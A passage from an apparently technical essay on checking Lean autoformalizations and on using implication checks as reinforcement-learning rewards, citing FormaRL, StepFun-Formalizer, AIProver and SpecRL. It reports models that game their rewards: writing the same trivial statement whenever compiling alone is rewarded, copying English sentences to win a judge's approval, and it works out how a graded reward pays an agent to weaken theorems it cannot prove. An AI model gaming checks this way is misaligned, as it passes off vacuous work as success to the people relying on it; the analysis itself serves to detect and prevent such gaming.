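  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 1 / 2)]
```

The same proof works for 1/4 and for 1/2, because the translation requires only that the number be an upper bound. A faithful version would also require the function to reach this value somewhere on the interval, which would rule out 1/2.

If a theorem instead concludes that an unknown equals the answer, also proving it with a different answer shows that the statement is vacuous. In the problem about a point at distance √n from the origin, if both n = 52 and n = 53 can be proved from a translation's hypotheses, those hypotheses are contradictory. This test catches errors like D's without anyone having to find the contradiction. It doesn't apply to questions with several right answers, such as "find a prime above 100".

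The idea also applies to theorems that have no answer to replace. Reversing the inequality in C turns its conclusion into a claim about minima, and C's proof still works with x = y. A's proof fails after the same change because it uses Mathlib's theorem about maxima, and the version about minima needs a different theorem. That version is also true, so being able to prove both versions of A isn't evidence against it. The test therefore has to reuse the same proof, preferably as a finished proof term, because an automatic tactic might find a different proof.

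This test would also flag D, whose proof works for any conclusion. It wouldn't decide between A and E, because both proofs need an actual theorem about maxima. That choice still depends on which sets and functions the English sentence covers.

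## Use implication checks as a training reward

The checks described so far help choose among translations a model has already written, but they can also be used in training to change what the model writes. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each problem, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

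### Why a reward for proofs favors weak statements

A simple reward is 1 for a statement that compiles and has a complete proof, and 0 otherwise. In the running pool, B gets 0 because it is false, while A, C, D and E can all get 1. But A's proof needs a theorem from Mathlib, whereas C and D have one-line proofs. A model will succeed more often with statements like C and D, so it learns to write them.

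When *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model only for translations that compiled, the model quickly learned to write the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. When the reward depended only on a language model's verdict that the translation matched the English, the trained model put English sentences from the problem into its answer. Requiring both raised a small model's accuracy on ProofNet from 4.0% to 26.2%, with 859 training problems and no reference translations. *MathForm* (2026) uses the same combination with a different judge.

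The judge is then the weak point. DeepSeek-V3, the judge for most of FormaRL's training, accepted about 6% of deliberately altered ProofNet translations. The model that measured the final accuracy accepted about 20%. If a judge like the second one makes independent errors, the chance that it accepts at least one of eight wrong translations is

1 − 0.797⁸ ≈ 0.84,

and training would reinforce whatever it accepted.

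Also requiring a proof doesn't solve this. To make training data for *AIProver*, a language model translated theorems and proofs from Mizar, an older proof assistant, into Lean. An automatic check found that 48.2% of the 9,374 compiled results it examined were degenerate. In 70 results the conclusion was "True", and a judge still approved 10 of those.

### Reward only equivalence with a reference

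*StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the judge with an implication check. A translation receives a reward of 1 if it is equivalent to a reference under the strictest form of BEq, which allows only `exact?`, and 0 otherwise. With A as the reference, a perfect proof of C receives 0 because `exact?` can't derive A from C.

The strict check also gives 0 to some faithful translations, which may push a model towards the reference's wording. To estimate how many it misses, Wu and colleagues added back BEq's language model. The check then found only three more correct translations among 320 and took four times as long, though a newer language model might help it find more.

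Training used about 5,800 problems with references that people had written or reviewed. The smaller of two models, with 7 billion parameters, went through 450 steps of reinforcement learning. Its average reward rose from 0.232 to 0.347, and the share of test problems it translated correctly on the first try rose from 25.8% to 30.3%. The larger model ended with scores of 40.5% on FormalMATH-Lite and 26.7% on ProverBench, two collections of formal problems. Kimina-Autoformalizer, an earlier specialized model, scored 35.1% and 13.3% respectively.

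The rise of 4.5 percentage points is the difference between one model's scores before and after reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues ran ablations, removing one component at a time, but only on the data used before this stage. No run replaced the equivalence reward with a reward for compiling or a judge's approval, so the gain can only be attributed to the stage as a whole. The test scores also come from the same check as the reward. In a small but more independent review, experts judged 50.0% of the new model's translations correct, compared with 35.7% for Kimina-Autoformalizer, but that difference reflects the whole system, not just reinforcement learning.

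### Give partial credit for one direction

Under an all-or-nothing reward, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because no attempt scores above average. *AIProver* therefore uses a graded reward to train an agent that writes both a theorem and its proof. The extended BEq+ check compares the agent's theorem with a reference.

| Proof | Neither direction proved | One direction proved | Both directions proved |
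|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

An attempt that produces no Lean file earns 0, and a file that doesn't type-check earns 0.05. Within the range in the last cell, the reward depends on how close the proof's length is to the reference proof's.

The table is based on a statement score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A score of 0.5 means one direction of implication was proved, whether the candidate is weaker or stronger than the reference, according to the appendix on the extended check. The original BEq+ tried the second direction only if the first succeeded, so *AIProver* reruns the check with the two statements swapped when the first direction fails.

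Because of partial credit, a complete proof of a strictly weaker theorem earns 0.60, more than the 0.50 earned by the exact theorem with an unfinished proof. *AIProver* justifies its reward by arguing that a flawless proof of the wrong theorem isn't useful, but the reward follows that principle only when neither the wrong theorem nor the intended one implies the other.

Suppose four attempts at one problem earn 0.60 for a weaker theorem with a complete proof, 0.50 for the exact theorem with an unfinished proof, 0.30 for an unrelated theorem with a complete proof, and 0.05 for a file that doesn't type-check. The average is about 0.36. Training makes the first two attempts more likely, and it favors the weaker theorem over the exact one.

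Whether weakening pays depends on the chance p of finishing the exact theorem's proof. Ignoring the adjustment for length, stating the exact theorem earns on average

0.90p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.50 + 0.40p.

A weaker theorem that the agent can always prove receives a reward of 0.60. The agent therefore gets more reward by weakening the theorem when p is below 0.25, which is likely for the hardest problems. Lowering the score for one direction from 0.5 to 0.3 would remove the inversion, since a complete proof of a weaker theorem would then receive 0.48.

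*AIProver* also discards pairs in which automation can prove either statement alone. The appendix describes this test as a step before accepting a match, so it is unclear whether a pair with only one proved direction must also pass. If it must, C, which has a one-line proof, earns 0.30 against the reference A. If not, C can earn 0.60. Either way, the test doesn't catch a weakened research theorem that the agent can prove but the automatic tactics can't.

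The test could also reject good translations. The references come from Mathlib and CSLib, a computer science library, and the check runs with Mathlib loaded, so automation may find the reference theorem itself in the library. A correct translation then avoids rejection only through the exception for pairs that `exact?` has connected.

### What AIProver's results say about the reward

*AIProver* reports results on 771 research-level problems that have no Lean reference, with four attempts at each. An answer counts as correct only if two language models approve it in every comparison they make. This makes the test more independent of the reward than StepFun-Formalizer's.

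| System | Compiles | Right theorem, proof may be unfinished | Right theorem, complete proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and harness | 57.6% | 19.8% | 15.7% |
| Original model, evolved harness | 84.4% | 28.7% | 22.6% |
| Trained model, evolved harness | 94.8% | 39.0% | 36.7% |

The harness is the software that runs the model's tools and controls what the model does next. With the final system as an assistant, the coding agent Claude Code produced a complete proof of the right theorem 79.8% of the time, up from 41.9%.

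No ablation isolates the effect of the graded reward, since no run used an all-or-nothing reward or dropped the comparison with the reference. The search for a better harness also used the graded reward, so it contributed to the second row as well as the third. The last step, which added 14.1 percentage points, combined reinforcement learning with further changes to the harness and an earlier stage of fine-tuning. When tested alone without tools, that earlier stage lowered the share of complete, correct answers from 3.0% to 1.4%. This suggests that most of the gain came later, but *AIProver* credits the training stages jointly.

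The results also don't show whether the agent learned to weaken theorems. After training, the agent completely proved a correctly stated theorem for nearly every problem where it had stated one (36.7 out of 39.0). This could be because it got better at proving theorems, or because it switched to a weaker theorem whenever the exact one was too hard to prove. Counting how many of the wrong theorems follow from the right one would help distinguish these explanations.

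### Rerank without retraining

Mohammad and Sheikh call their probe score a reward, but they use it only to choose and repair outputs, so the model doesn't change. Choosing and repairing outputs this way cut the share of unfaithful ones by 47% with four candidates per claim, and further, to 8.7%, with eight.

Training on the same score would be riskier than reranking with it. With a strong prover, the probes can't distinguish A from C, D or E. This weakness can make reranking select a bad candidate only if one is already in the pool, whereas training would make such candidates more common. BEq+ has a similar problem, because training with it tends to produce more of the kinds of pair it wrongly accepts.

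### Rewards that compare candidates only with each other

A strength order needs no reference, so it could serve as a training reward. The model would write a group of translations, Lean would check the implications between them, and each translation's score would depend on its place in the order. There seems to be no published experiment that trains an autoformalizer this way, so what follows is reasoning from the running pool, with related experiments where they exist.

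| Reward | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the other four that are equivalent, by any proof | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Share of the other four that are equivalent, by logic alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of the others it implies, by logic alone | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if proved and no other proved candidate is stronger, by logic alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

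If the reward is for agreement between candidates and any proof of implication counts, all true statements agree with each other, so the model can get full marks by writing any easy truth every time. A model did much the same when Huang, Jin and colleagues rewarded compiling alone. Logic-only implication avoids this, but the five candidates would get no reward because no two are equivalent.

In a group with repeated readings, agreement rewards whichever is common. Suppose the model produces reading i with probability pᵢ. In a large group, that reading earns about pᵢ, and the average reward is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. A reading becomes more likely only if

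pᵢ > p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Suppose the model produces B 50% of the time, A 40% of the time, and many different rare errors the rest of the time. The squared probabilities sum to about 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. B's probability is above that and A's is below it, so B gains and A loses, even though A is faithful. The next round starts with B further ahead. Agreement would help if A were the more common reading, but the reward doesn't depend on which reading is faithful.

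*StepFun-Formalizer* comes closest to testing this on formal statements. Before reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues had Kimina-Autoformalizer translate each of about 256,000 problems 16 times, grouped the translations with BEq, and kept one from the largest group as training data. On FormalMATH-Lite, this vote raised Kimina-Autoformalizer's accuracy from 35.1% to 45.9%. Agreement can therefore be a useful signal when the model is often right.

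But a language model then discarded 28% of the winning translations for faults such as triviality or contradictory hypotheses. Leaving the selected data out of training lowered the final model's first-try score by only 0.6 points on ProverBench and 1.3 on CombiBench. There was no comparison run with randomly chosen translations.

A majority-vote reward also exists for ordinary mathematics problems. In the version that *JURY-RL* (2026) describes, an attempt earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common answer in the group. For security policies, Acar and Goldweber found that selecting by largest class gave a different candidate than selecting by their graph in 67 of 152 pools, so rewarding agreement would often have favored a different reading from the graph's.

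If the reward measures strength by counting how many other candidates a translation implies, B scores highest in the pool. Training would favor statements even stronger than B, because dropping more hypotheses raises the reward. A contradiction would get the maximum reward, since it implies every other candidate.

Requiring a proof removes B but leaves the proved statements A and E unranked. Counting how many statements in the pool each one implies would put A ahead of E, but only because the pool happens to contain a weakened version of A. Adding two weakened versions of E to the pool would reverse the order. If the relation ranked E above A, E would earn the whole reward.

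Requiring a proof also doesn't limit how strong a statement can be. The statement "A and E" is provable and stronger than either A or E alone, and a model could keep adding theorems to it.

Program specifications do have such a limit. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write specifications for finished programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. If a specification passes the verifier, its reward increases with each impossible result it rules out. For a program that returns the largest number in a list, one test pairs the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 with the result 100. A specification that requires only a result at least as large as every element allows 100, while one that also requires the result to be in the list rejects it.

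On programs unlike those in its training data, the trained model's rate of verified specifications was a relative 50% higher than with supervised training alone, and its completeness score was 26% higher. The reward works because the strongest correct specification describes exactly what the program does. When formalizing an English sentence, however, the strongest provable theorem does not necessarily match the sentence's meaning.

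The order may be more useful for withholding rewards. A program could give a reward of 0 to any candidate that fails the tests for false, trivial and vacuous statements, and pass the rest to a judge that reads the English. But training would then favor statements just strong enough to pass these tests, such as the extreme value theorem for polynomials on [0, 1].
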